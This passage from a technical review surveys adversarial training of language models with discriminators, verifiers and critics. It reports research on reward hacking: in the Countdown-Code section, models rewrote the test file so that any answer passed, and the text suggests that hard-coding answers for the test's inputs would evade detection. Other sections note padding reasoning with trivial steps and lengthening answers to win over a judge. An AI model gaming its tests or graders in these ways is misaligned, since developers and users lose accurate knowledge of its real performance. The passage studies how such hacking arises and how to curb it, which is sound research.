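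The selection method also favours the student. Chi and colleagues saved a version of the model every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable answer lengths. Picking the best of dozens of noisy scores inflates the result. The teacher had only one version, so GAD's 0.4-point lead over it could easily come from selection alone. The comparison with fine-tuned models is fairer because they went through the same selection.

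Answer length is another problem. On LMSYS, the student's answers grew from 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329. The judge is instructed to consider the level of detail, which a longer answer can more easily provide. If the extra length raised the student's score, that part of the gain came from writing less like the teacher.

Human annotators also compared GAD's answers with those of the original and fine-tuned models. GAD won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every pairing. These results are good evidence that GAD improves on fine-tuning. But the annotators didn't compare GAD's answers with the teacher's, so the claim that GAD matches GPT-5-Chat is based only on GPT-4o's scores.

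### RARO: one model in both roles

Cai and colleagues' method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. In RARO, a single set of weights plays both the policy and the discriminator. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and answers it. As the discriminator (which Cai and colleagues call a critic), it reads a demonstrated answer and a policy answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks out the demonstration or declares a tie. The rewards are

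$$R_{\text{discriminator}}=\mathbb{1}[\text{picks the demonstration}]+\tau_{\text{d}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}]$$

$$R_{\text{policy}}=\mathbb{1}[\text{discriminator picks the policy's answer}]+\tau_{\text{p}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, $\tau_{\text{d}}$ was 0.55 and $\tau_{\text{p}}$ was 0.6.

The tie option matters most when the policy becomes good. Suppose its answers are indistinguishable from the demonstrations. A discriminator that has to choose is right half the time, so the policy's rewards are randomly 0 or 1, and each update reinforces answers that were rewarded by chance. With the tie option, the discriminator gets an average reward of 0.5 for guessing and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it declares a tie. Every policy answer then gets a reward of 0.6, and because the rewards are equal, the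 policy doesn't change. In the mathematics runs, the discriminator's rate of declaring ties levelled off at about 70%.

RARO also keeps all the policy's past answers in a replay buffer. Half of the discriminator's training pairs come from this buffer and half from the current batch. The buffer is meant to prevent cycling, in which the policy returns to an old trick once the discriminator no longer detects it. When Cai and colleagues removed the buffer, the discriminator's reward began to fluctuate sharply after about 300 steps, and the discriminator eventually labeled every pair a tie.

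They also removed the other parts one at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the DeepMath set of mathematics problems.

| Version of RARO | Accuracy on DeepMath (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3 |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4 |
| No tie option | 38.6 |
| Discriminator sees one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Discriminator doesn't reason first | 35.9 |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 |

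Cai and colleagues resampled the test problems and estimated a standard deviation of about 1.9 points for each accuracy. The 2.7-point drop without ties is therefore suggestive but not conclusive, and the estimate doesn't cover variation between training runs, which had misled the early text GAN researchers. The evidence for the replay buffer and the discriminator's reasoning is stronger. Removing either one lowered accuracy to about the 35.7% that plain fine-tuning reached.

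### How close RARO comes to a verifier

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. Two have a verifier, which they withheld from RARO and used for comparison. In the first, Countdown, the model must make 24 from four numbers, and the demonstrations are GPT-5's solutions. The second, DeepMath, has about 103,000 problems with known answers. The third task is poetry. Its demonstrations are published poems, and the score is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one.

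| | Countdown, 1.5B (%) | DeepMath, 7B (%) | Poetry, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Best alternative without a verifier | 40.7 | 49.3 | 5.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Training with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | none exists |

RARO beat the best alternative by 13.7 points on Countdown, 8.2 on DeepMath and 19.1 on poetry. It achieved 94% of the improvement from training with a verifier on Countdown, but only 60% on DeepMath. Checking a Countdown solution takes simple arithmetic, while judging a DeepMath answer can require solving the problem, and a discriminator that can't solve it has little basis for its judgment. Each RARO training step also took 15% to 32% longer than a step with a verifier, and RARO needed more steps.

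The Countdown model learned to try a combination, note that the result was too high, and try another, although the demonstrated answers didn't show this process. The discriminator saw only the final answers, so the model was free to reach them in its own way. It scored 33.1% when limited to 256 tokens of reasoning and 61.3% when allowed 4,096, while the fine-tuned model scored 40.7% at every length.

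However, the DeepMath result is limited evidence about learning without correct answers, because the demonstrations were all correct. Cai and colleagues discarded the dataset's worked solutions and used its known correct answers as demonstrations. Training with a verifier uses the same answers as a key. The experiment therefore shows that a discriminator can get much of the benefit of an answer key from unlabelled pairs. It doesn't show what happens when some demonstrations are wrong, as they would be in answers collected from a public forum. The Countdown demonstrations were also all correct, because the researchers dropped every puzzle that GPT-5 failed to solve.

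### Tasks with no right answer

Poetry is closer to the setting that RARO is meant for, and there the improvement is large but far from complete. The judge was again a language model, GPT-5, and RARO's poems reached a 25% win rate against the published ones, where 50% would mean that GPT-5 rated the two equal. Training was also less steady than in mathematics, with rewards and the validation score oscillating around an upward trend. This may be partly because Cai and colleagues set the discriminator's tie reward for poetry to 0.5, which is no more than it would expect to earn by guessing.

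*GLARE* (2026), by Huang, Tan and colleagues, used human judges to evaluate outputs on a different task. The model reads the first part of a meeting's transcript and a question that the meeting will take up, then writes the discussion that follows, including what each speaker says. The data come from 2,207 real meetings, many of them city council sessions. The discriminator learns to rank the real continuation above several of the model's attempts at once. The model is then trained with the discriminator's score as its reward and a KL penalty.

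For each pair of systems, three judges compared continuations of 50 meetings. Averaged over opponents, the fine-tuned model won 58% of comparisons on progress towards answering the question and 55% on resemblance to a real discussion, while GLARE won 66% and 70%. The real continuations did best on both measures. In one case, the model proposed postponing or withdrawing an item, whereas the real council had split off the uncontested part and approved it. The sample is small, but it is the best evidence here that a discriminator can help on an open-ended task, because people made the judgements and there was no answer key.

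GLARE's discriminator had 3 billion parameters and its generator 7 billion. Huang and colleagues made the discriminator smaller partly to keep it from dominating early on. Chi and colleagues got their best results with equal sizes, and Cai and colleagues wanted a discriminator at least as capable as the policy. The right balance probably depends on how hard it is to tell the two sources apart. Small details of speech may be enough to identify a real meeting, but recognising the correct answer to a hard equation requires mathematical skill.

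### When the model is its own discriminator

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no separate discriminator network. In each round, the previous version of the model, $p_t$, answers every prompt. The new version, $p_\theta$, then learns to favour the demonstration $y$ over that answer $y'$, with the loss

$$\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

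where $\ell$ falls as the number in brackets grows, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the update. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $\ell$ is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-z})$. If the new version makes the demonstration twice as likely as before and the old answer half as likely, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. Once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the demonstrations, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average and learning stops.

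In *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) object that SPIN treats every answer by the model as inferior. If the model solves a problem correctly but in different words from the demonstration, SPIN still lowers the probability of that solution. GAD is less prone to this problem because it compares the student's answers with each other and can reinforce the best of them.

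Wu and colleagues' own method, SGALM, gives one model both roles through prompts. To generate, the model sees four examples from the training set and writes a new one, including the question. To discriminate, it reads an example and a request to say whether it is "Real" or "Fake", and its score is

$$D(z)=\frac{p_\theta(\text{Real}\mid z)}{p_\theta(\text{Real}\mid z)+p_\theta(\text{Fake}\mid z)}$$

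Training then updates the model in both roles. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, science questions and programming.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.0 | 48.0 | 72.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.6 | 51.4 | 71.6 |
| SPIN | 69.3 | 48.9 | 71.2 |
| SGALM, generator updates only | 70.6 | 52.6 | 73.5 |
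| SGALM | 72.7 | 53.0 | 75.1 |

SGALM did best on all three, with margins of error between 1.2 and 2 points. But the version that updates only the generator, and never trains the model to tell real examples from generated ones, still achieved 4.5 of the 5.0 points gained on the science questions and 2.6 of the 4.8 on mathematics. Much of the benefit therefore came from rewarding the model using its own predictions of which examples are real, without adversarial training of the discriminator. The training sets were also very small, with only about 120 programming problems, which put ordinary fine-tuning at a disadvantage.

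Wu and colleagues saw no mode collapse, although after training, 28% of the mathematics problems the model wrote began with a bakery. They point out that a similar pattern was present before training and that the problems diverged after the first few words.

### Substance or surface?

A discriminator learns whatever separates the two sources most easily, which may not be the quality of the answers. If a teacher often uses bulleted lists, a student can look more like the teacher by writing lists. Such cues can be hard to spot, as SGALM shows. Before training, the model gave both real and generated examples scores near 0.99. After one round, real examples scored above 0.9 and generated ones below 0.2, yet Wu and colleagues could find no visible pattern that explained the difference. The discriminator scored unseen real examples just as highly, so it hadn't simply memorised the training set.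 The trained generator was still far from the equilibrium in Wu and colleagues' convergence proof, where both sources get equal scores. It could learn only because they compared the scores of generated examples with each other.

Fanconi and colleagues addressed the problem by changing the labels. A reasoning trace counts as positive if it comes from the expert, or if the model wrote it and reached the same final answer as the expert. The negatives are the model's traces with a different answer and expert traces that the researchers deliberately corrupted. Both classes now contain traces in the model's style and the expert's, so recognising the author helps the discriminator less. The reward for a token is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the reasoning is good. The reward is 0 when $D=0.5$ and about 2.2 when $D=0.9$.

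This method beat fine-tuning in 7 of 9 combinations of model and dataset when the discriminator scored only the last token of each trace. The gains were 14 to 16 points on school mathematics but mostly under 2 points on medical and general science questions, where the margins of error are larger. Scoring every token was riskier, and one model's accuracy in mathematics fell to 38%, compared with 70% after fine-tuning and 86% with the last-token reward. The method also compares final answers with the expert's, which amounts to using an answer key, so it doesn't rely on imitation alone.

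Some of the best evidence that discriminators learn substance comes from using them after training. Cai and colleagues had their 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the discriminator to choose one through a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. The policy had written all 16 answers, so the discriminator couldn't have succeeded by recognising their source. Fanconi and colleagues also used their reward to choose among 16 traces, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. When they inserted single errors into correct solutions, the largest drop in the reward fell within one token of the error 48% to 66% of the time, at least 36 percentage points above chance, though the discriminators had trained on corrupted solutions.

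These successes are all in tasks with definite answers. A DeepMath answer may be as short as "y = x", which leaves hardly any style to imitate, so a discriminator has to depend on whether the answer is right. Style makes up much more of the text in an essay or a chatbot's reply, and GAD's results there are mixed but encouraging. The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, yet it got a lower score from the judge, so GAD wasn't just copying phrases. But what GAD captured was still style, which Chi and colleagues describe as the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics".

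### Is the demonstrator a ceiling?

In the ideal game, the generator ends up matching the distribution of the demonstrations, including their mistakes. Suppose the demonstrator gets 10% of its answers wrong and the generator gets only 5% wrong. The best discriminator gives a wrong answer a score of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or 0.67, because errors are more common in the demonstrations. A correct answer scores 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95), or 0.49. The reward therefore pushes the generator to make more mistakes. RARO has the same problem in principle. Its discriminator gets no reward for preferring a policy answer that is better than the demonstration, so with enough training it should learn not to prefer such answers.

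Real discriminators are imperfect, which may let a student slightly surpass its teacher. A student that can't reproduce all of its teacher's habits may also leave out some of the bad ones. But none of these experiments reliably shows a student surpassing its teacher. RARO's poems and GLARE's meetings fell short of the human originals, and GAD's lead over GPT-5-Chat is small enough that selection and longer answers could explain it.

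The demonstrations limit how good the model's answers can become, but the model can still improve a great deal within that limit. Although the demonstrated solutions for Countdown puzzles were all correct, a model fine-tuned on them solved only 41% of new puzzles. RARO taught it a search method that raised this to 54%. For a model to surpass the demonstrator, the trainer needs a way to recognise correct answers to problems the demonstrator would have got wrong, which the demonstrations alone can't provide.

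## What does a discriminator add when answers can be checked?

GAD and RARO use a discriminator in place of a verifier. When a task has a verifier, the usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives an output a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails.

This reward depends only on whether the output passes. A model can fix a one-line bug by rewriting the whole program, which leaves the programmer with unfamiliar code to review. It can also find one kind of output that scores well and stop producing any other. If the test is faulty, the model may earn the reward without doing the task. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues at MIT (2026) tried to solve these problems with Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), which combines the verifier with a discriminator.

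### Multiplying the two scores

VARL's reward for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y)=V(x,y)\times D(\phi(y),x)$$

$V$ is the verifier's result, 1 or 0. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration, usually one written by a person. The feature map $\phi$ selects which information about the output the discriminator receives.

Suppose the model writes four fixes for a buggy program. Two fail the tests, one passes but rewrites everything ($D=0.1$), and one passes with a small edit ($D=0.7$). A fix that fails the tests gets a reward of 0 however human it looks, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.2. Damani and colleagues use GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 and +0.5. The small edit becomes more likely, and the rewrite becomes less likely even though it is correct, because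 its reward is below the mean.

The average reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average discriminator score of the outputs that pass. An output must therefore pass to receive any reward, but a model's average reward can rise even if its pass rate falls. For example, if the pass rate fell from 65% to 60% and the average score of passing outputs rose from 0.40 to 0.45, the average reward would rise from 0.26 to 0.27.

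Some adversarial methods use the log-odds, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, as the reward instead of $D$. If the log-odds were multiplied by a correctness score of 0 or 1, a correct fix with $D=0.2$ would score −1.39 while a failed fix would score 0, so the model could raise its reward by getting answers wrong. Using $D$ avoids this and keeps every reward between 0 and 1, which makes the updates less noisy.

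### Choosing what to imitate

The feature map $\phi$ lets the designer hide superficial cues, such as length, from the discriminator. For bug fixing, $\phi$ removes the model's reasoning, because the human demonstrations contain only the corrected code. For stories, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writes a short description of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and the discriminator reads only this description.

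When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full stories, it relied heavily on length. The generator's stories then swung between long and short, and their quality reward was lower. A feature map $\phi$ limits the ways the discriminator can go wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that the discriminator will judge substance. The designer also has to know in advance which features matter, and the model gets no reward for imitating anything that $\phi$ leaves out.

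Damani and colleagues took four steps to keep training stable:

- The discriminator trains only on model outputs that pass the verifier. It would otherwise spend its capacity on telling human work from obvious failures, which the verifier already rejects.
- The discriminator has a warm-up of 20 steps before the generator starts learning.
- Half of the model outputs it trains on are recent, and half are a random sample of all the passing outputs so far. As in RARO, this replay buffer guards against cycling.
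- The discriminator updates only when its accuracy on the latest outputs is below 80%, which keeps it from getting too far ahead of the generator.

These measures reduced the instability of adversarial training but, by the researchers' own account, did not eliminate it.

### Bug fixes and stories

The bug-fixing experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programs that people had submitted to programming competitions. It used 22,000 examples for training and 500 for testing, each with unit tests and a human correction. VARL raised the share of bugs the model fixed from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as the human ones. Training on the verifier alone reached similar accuracy, but the edits were very large, despite a prompt not to rewrite everything.

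In one example, the buggy program used Python's sort command in a way that discarded the list and used the wrong symbol for a power. The VARL model corrected both mistakes and changed nothing else. The fine-tuned model corrected only the symbol. The verifier-trained model replaced the program with a shorter one that computed something else, and failed.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model on the discriminator's score alone. The model made small edits but fixed no more bugs than before. RARO's discriminator did raise accuracy in mathematics without a verifier, probably because it reasons before judging and compares two answers. VARL's discriminator scores one output without written reasoning, and a correct program is usually harder to recognise that way than a small edit.

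For stories, Damani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,000 writing prompts from Reddit with highly rated human responses. Stories can't be checked with unit tests, so Gemini served as the verifier, comparing the model's story with the human one and picking the better. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, judged the final results on 200 test prompts with different instructions. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, and training on Gemini's verdicts alone raised it slightly more.

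That slightly higher win rate came with a large loss of variety. More than half of the verifier-trained model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from people or from the other methods. GPT-5.5 labelled each story on 15 features, such as genre, pacing and type of ending. The verifier-trained model's labels were the least varied and the furthest from the human distribution. VARL's stories were much more varied and closer to the human ones.

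| | VARL | Verifier only | Discriminator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 65% fixed, small edits | Similar accuracy, very large edits | No gain in accuracy, small edits |
| Stories | 22% win rate, varied | Slightly higher win rate, least varied | Slight gain in win rate, close to human stories |
| Countdown-Code | 60% solved, 1% hacking | Over 96% hacking | Little gain in accuracy, little hacking |

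The story measures favour VARL somewhat, because its discriminator read descriptions that covered tone, wordiness and richness of imagery, and several of GPT-5.5's 15 features measure the same things. VARL's match to the human distribution on those features is therefore unsurprising. The win rates also come entirely from a language model's comparisons of the stories, not from human readers. The bug-fixing result is more solid, because unit tests measured accuracy and a count of inserted and deleted tokens measured the size of the edits.

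### Why a KL penalty does less

A simpler way to keep a model's outputs natural is to fine-tune it on the demonstrations, then train it on the verifier with a KL penalty that holds it near the fine-tuned version. Damani and colleagues tried this on stories with penalty strengths $\beta=0$, 0.001 and 0.01. The strongest penalty preserved some of the variety but lowered the win rate, and the stories were still less human-like than VARL's.

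A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the fine-tuned model writes ominous stories 10% of the time, and the new model always does so but is otherwise unchanged. The probability of each ominous story has risen tenfold, so the KL divergence is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. At $\beta=0.01$, the penalty is only 0.023, which a small improvement in win rate would offset. With a much larger $\beta$, the penalty would outweigh that improvement, but it would also discourage useful changes.

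A discriminator reacts much more strongly. If 10% of human stories are ominous and all of the model's are, the best discriminator gives an ominous story a score of 0.10/(0.10 + 1), or about 0.09. A story with any other tone scores close to 1. The model therefore loses most of its reward by writing only ominous stories, and can recover it by varying the tone, without giving up anything else it has learned.

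### A test that the model can rewrite

Damani and colleagues used the Countdown-Code task to see whether a discriminator could make up for a faulty verifier. As in ordinary Countdown, the model must combine numbers to reach a target. It receives two files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and must return both. The training reward comes from running the returned solution against the returned test, so the model can earn it by changing the test to accept anything. To measure true accuracy, the researchers ran each solution against the original test.

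The experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 puzzles and tested it on 800. OpenAI's o4-mini produced the demonstrations, and it cheated in 10% of them by tampering with the test. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, almost as high as training on the original test, and only 1% of its outputs earned the reward by cheating. Training on the flawed verifier alone led to cheating in more than 96% of outputs at every strength of KL penalty, so the model honestly solved fewer than 4% of the puzzles, far fewer than before training.

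Damani and colleagues found that adding the two scores instead of multiplying them did much worse on Countdown-Code, although it made little difference to bug fixing. To see why adding can fail, suppose that an honest attempt looks fairly typical of the demonstrations ($D=0.6$), that an output with a rewritten test does not ($D=0.05$) but always passes, and that the model can solve 20% of the puzzles honestly. If the trainer added the scores, honest attempts would average 0.8 and cheating would score 1.05, so the model would learn to cheat. With multiplication, honest attempts average 0.12 and cheating scores 0.05.

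The VARL model began to cheat after about 30 training steps, but the rate soon fell back to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an output came from the model. On this account, the discriminator penalises cheating because it is more frequent in the model's outputs than in the demonstrations, not because it is wrong. An ideal discriminator would therefore stop penalising cheating when it fell to 10% of the model's passing outputs, its share in the demonstrations, and would favour it below that level. The 1% in the experiment is lower than the theory predicts, possibly because a model that has nearly stopped cheating produces too few examples of it for the reward to reinforce.

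A discriminator can therefore protect a flawed verifier only if the demonstrations are mostly honest and the cheating looks different from honest work. Countdown-Code meets the second condition unusually well, because every honest output returns the test file unchanged. Cheating would be harder to detect if the model left the test file alone and wrote code that recognised the test's inputs and returned stored answers. Such code might look ordinary, and a larger model than the 3-billion-parameter one used here would be better at writing it.

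### When the discriminator isn't enough

A musical experiment shows both the benefit and the limits of a discriminator. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small model to accompany a melody with chords while a musician plays. The model has no access to upcoming notes. Its main reward comes from other models that score how well the chords fit the melody. Reinforcement learning on this reward led it to repeat a few safe chords.

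The researchers added a discriminator that compares the model's chord sequences with those in real songs. They updated it only when it misclassified the model's chords as real fairly often, so that it wouldn't overpower the model. After a warm-up, they updated it just 27 times during the model's last 800 updates. In the table, harmony is the share of the time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is an estimate of the number of distinct chord patterns.

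| | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and the gain in diversity was several times larger than the variation between runs. The gain in harmony was only about as large as that variation.

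Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system and rated it higher than an earlier accompaniment model for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. But the earlier model had trained on fewer songs and lacked another term that encourages variety, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator.

The reward also included simple rules against invalid output, long silences and excessive repetition. When Wu and colleagues removed these rules and kept the discriminator, the model began to produce sequences that weren't valid chords. The system adds its rewards together, so a high score for fitting the melody may have offset a low score from the discriminator, as in the additive version of Countdown-Code. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456, as training then put more emphasis on sounding like a real song and less on fitting the melody.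 When a designer can state a rule exactly, enforcing it directly is safer than relying on a discriminator to learn it.

### Judging the reasoning in slices

VARL and the music system use a discriminator mainly to improve qualities the main reward leaves out. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses one to help the model get more answers right. A solution to a hard mathematical problem can take thousands of tokens, and a reward for the final answer alone gives no credit to reasoning that was nearly correct.

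The system splits the reasoning at natural breaks into slices of up to about 320 tokens. The discriminator briefly analyses each slice and marks it as sound (1) or unsound (0). The model's reward is the verifier's result for the final answer plus the average mark. A wrong answer with nine sound slices out of ten earns 0.9, while one with three earns 0.3, so the model can learn from the difference.

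Slices of 320 to 800 tokens gave about 61% accuracy on a contest mathematics test, compared with 57.4% for 160-token slices and 56.8% for 1,440-token slices. Short slices often contain no error, and very long ones nearly always contain at least one, so in both cases most slices get the same mark.

The discriminator has two rewards of its own. The first is Goodfellow's original objective, which rewards it for telling the model's slices from reference slices. This treats all of the model's slices as fakes, including the sound ones. The second rewards it for marking slices as sound when they lead to a correct final answer and as unsound when they lead to a wrong one. A correct early step therefore counts as unsound if a later mistake makes the answer wrong. Liu and colleagues give the second reward half the weight of the first.

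Averaging the marks also lets the model raise its score without reasoning any better. If eight slices out of ten are sound, the average is 0.8, but adding ten slices of trivial, correct statements would raise it to 0.9. Liu and colleagues recognise that a model could learn to write plausible but shallow steps. Their main defence is to keep training the discriminator, though the verifier's reward for a correct answer also limits how much the model can gain from this.

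### How much the discriminator contributed

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (ICLR 2026) reports results on seven sets of mathematics problems. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 54.0% to 61.3%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 43.7% to 53.7%. Both models had already learned to reason by training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

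These figures compare the trained models with their starting points, so they include whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would have achieved. For the Qwen model, Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of each part.

| Training of the Qwen model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Plus an off-the-shelf model as a fixed judge | 56.7 | 40.4 |
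| Plus a fixed discriminator, fine-tuned to judge slices | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Plus a co-trained discriminator, agreement reward only | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Plus a co-trained discriminator, reference reward only | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Plus a co-trained discriminator, both rewards | 61.3 | 44.3 |

On the 2024 exam, ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for 2.3 of the 7.3 points gained, and the discriminator accounted for the other 5.0. A fixed discriminator provided 2.3 of those 5.0 points, and co-training it with the model added the other 2.7. On the 2025 exam, the discriminator added 3.6 points, including 2.3 from co-training. Training time rose modestly, from 16 hours to 19.

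The smaller differences in the table are less certain. Each year's exam has 30 problems, and Liu and colleagues averaged 30 attempts at each problem. Random variation between attempts could by itself give each score a standard error of up to 1.7 points, so it isn't clear that using both of the discriminator's rewards is better than using one. The 5-point gain is more convincing, especially since a similar pattern appears in both years.

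Some of this gain may have come from learning from stronger models. Before co-training, the discriminator learned how to judge slices by training on o4-mini's verdicts for a tenth of the training data, and the reference slices came from DeepSeek-R1. The model trained only on final answers had neither. A fairer comparison would give it the same material, for instance by fine-tuning it on DeepSeek-R1's solutions before reinforcement learning.

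In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a discriminator to recognise the reasoning of Google's Gemini, then used it to train a model that never saw Gemini's reasoning directly. Ten students with expertise in the subject could tell the model's slices from Gemini's 82% of the time before this training and 56% of the time afterwards, which is close to guessing. The reference reward can clearly teach a model to sound like a stronger one. The higher exam scores suggest that it also improves the reasoning, but the experiments don't separate the two effects.

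In another test, Liu and colleagues dropped the final-answer reward and stopped each solution after three slices, so the model learned only from the discriminator's judgments of its opening steps. This model scored 57.7% on the 2024 exam after 6 hours of training, while the model that learned from final answers scored 56.3% after 16 hours. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, but training took much less time. The result also suggests that a discriminator that has learned to judge reasoning could be useful for mathematical proofs, which may have no final answer to check.

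## How can a model be trained against a critic of its own outputs?

A discriminator usually returns only a score, but a critic can point to a particular fault, such as a wrong date of birth in a biography. What the critic learns depends on its reward. In cooperative self-critique, the critic is rewarded when its comments help the generator improve the answer, while in adversarial self-critique it is rewarded when the generator fails. Only the adversarial reward encourages the critic to look for faults that the generator can't repair, but it requires a verifier to discourage false objections.

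### Critics that help

Cooperative critics are the older kind. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, and large models could improve their own summaries by critiquing them. Later that year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used self-critique to produce training data. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and is then fine-tuned on the rewritten answers. OpenAI trained CriticGPT (2024) with RLHF to find bugs in code, including bugs that people had inserted on purpose. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that critics like CriticGPT are hard to scale because they rely heavily on critiques annotated by people.

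That paper's method, CTRL, bases its reward on the revision instead. The critic comments on a program, the generator revises it, and tests show whether the new version works. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Critique-RL* that this kind of reward is not enough. In their experiments, the generator solved a mathematics problem, the critic judged the solution right or wrong and commented on it, and the generator revised it. The researchers trained only the critic. They checked both attempts against an answer key and tried three ways of turning the results into a reward for the critic.

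| First answer → revision | Revision is right | Change in correctness | Bonus for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rewards taught the critic to suggest too few changes, so it preserved right answers but repaired few wrong ones. The generator alone already got 66% of the school problems right, so a critic that approved everything would receive the first reward about two-thirds of the time. The bonus for repairs made the critic suggest changes too often and turn more right answers into wrong ones, because the penalty for spoiling a right answer was only 0.2, while the reward for repairing a wrong one was 1. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind.

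Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. In the first, it earns reward only for correct verdicts on the original answer. In the second, it earns reward for correct revisions, plus a smaller reward (weighted at 0.2) for correct verdicts, and a KL penalty keeps it close to the first-stage version. With a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH collection of contest problems, accuracy after revision was 58.4% with this critic, 53.9% with one trained on CTRL's reward, and 51.8% with one that had only been fine-tuned. The two-stage critic's verdicts were correct 85% of the time, compared with 68% for the fine-tuned critic. The generator scored 45.7% without a critic, but it had only one attempt, so the comparisons between critics are fairer.

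### RLAC: looking for the worst fault

An adversarial critic can make a different job cheaper, which is checking outputs that have to meet many requirements. A program has to handle empty inputs, negative numbers and countless other cases, and every claim in a biography has to be true. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, start from a simple identity. Let $R(x,y,c)$ be 1 if output $y$ to prompt $x$ meets requirement $c$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

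$$\prod_{c}R(x,y,c)=\min_{c}R(x,y,c)$$

Both sides equal 1 if the output meets every requirement, and 0 if it fails even one. A trainer who knew the worst requirement for each output would therefore need to check only that one. RLAC, which stands for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, trains a critic to find it. The objective is

$$\max_{\text{generator}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y,c)]$$

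where the generator writes $y$ and the critic chooses $c$. This is close to Mądry's formula for image classifiers, with a search over requirements in place of the search over altered pictures.

Suppose the generator writes eight sentences about Marie Curie that contain 30 factual claims, all true except that the second sentence gives her year of birth as 1869 instead of 1867. Training then works as follows:

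1. The critic reads the biography and returns a sentence number, the claim it objects to and a short reason. In this case it picks sentence 2 and the claim that Curie was born in 1869.
2. The verifier checks that sentence 2 really makes this claim. Otherwise the critic could earn reward by inventing an error that the generator never made.
3. The verifier looks the claim up in Wikipedia and finds that it is false.
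4. The critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0.

If the critic had objected to Curie's two Nobel Prizes, the verifier would have found that claim true, and the generator would have received a reward of 1 despite the wrong date. A single reward can therefore be too high, but never too low as long as the verifier is right. If the critic finds the false date with probability $p$, this biography receives $1-p$ on average, while a flawless one always receives 1, so the gap between them is $p$. A critic that picked one of the 30 claims at random would produce a gap of only $1/30$, or about 0.03. A critic with $p=0.7$ would give the generator a far clearer signal. Averaging over every claim would give the flawed biography 0.97, which is also a gap of only 0.03.

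The generator writes ten biographies of each person, and the critic raises four objections to each biography. Wu and colleagues turn the verdicts into preference pairs and train both models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss has the same form as SPIN's. The generator learns to favour biographies that passed over those that failed, and the critic learns to favour confirmed objections over rejected ones. If all ten biographies pass or all ten fail, the generator has no pair to learn from.

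### Fewer checks, slightly better biographies

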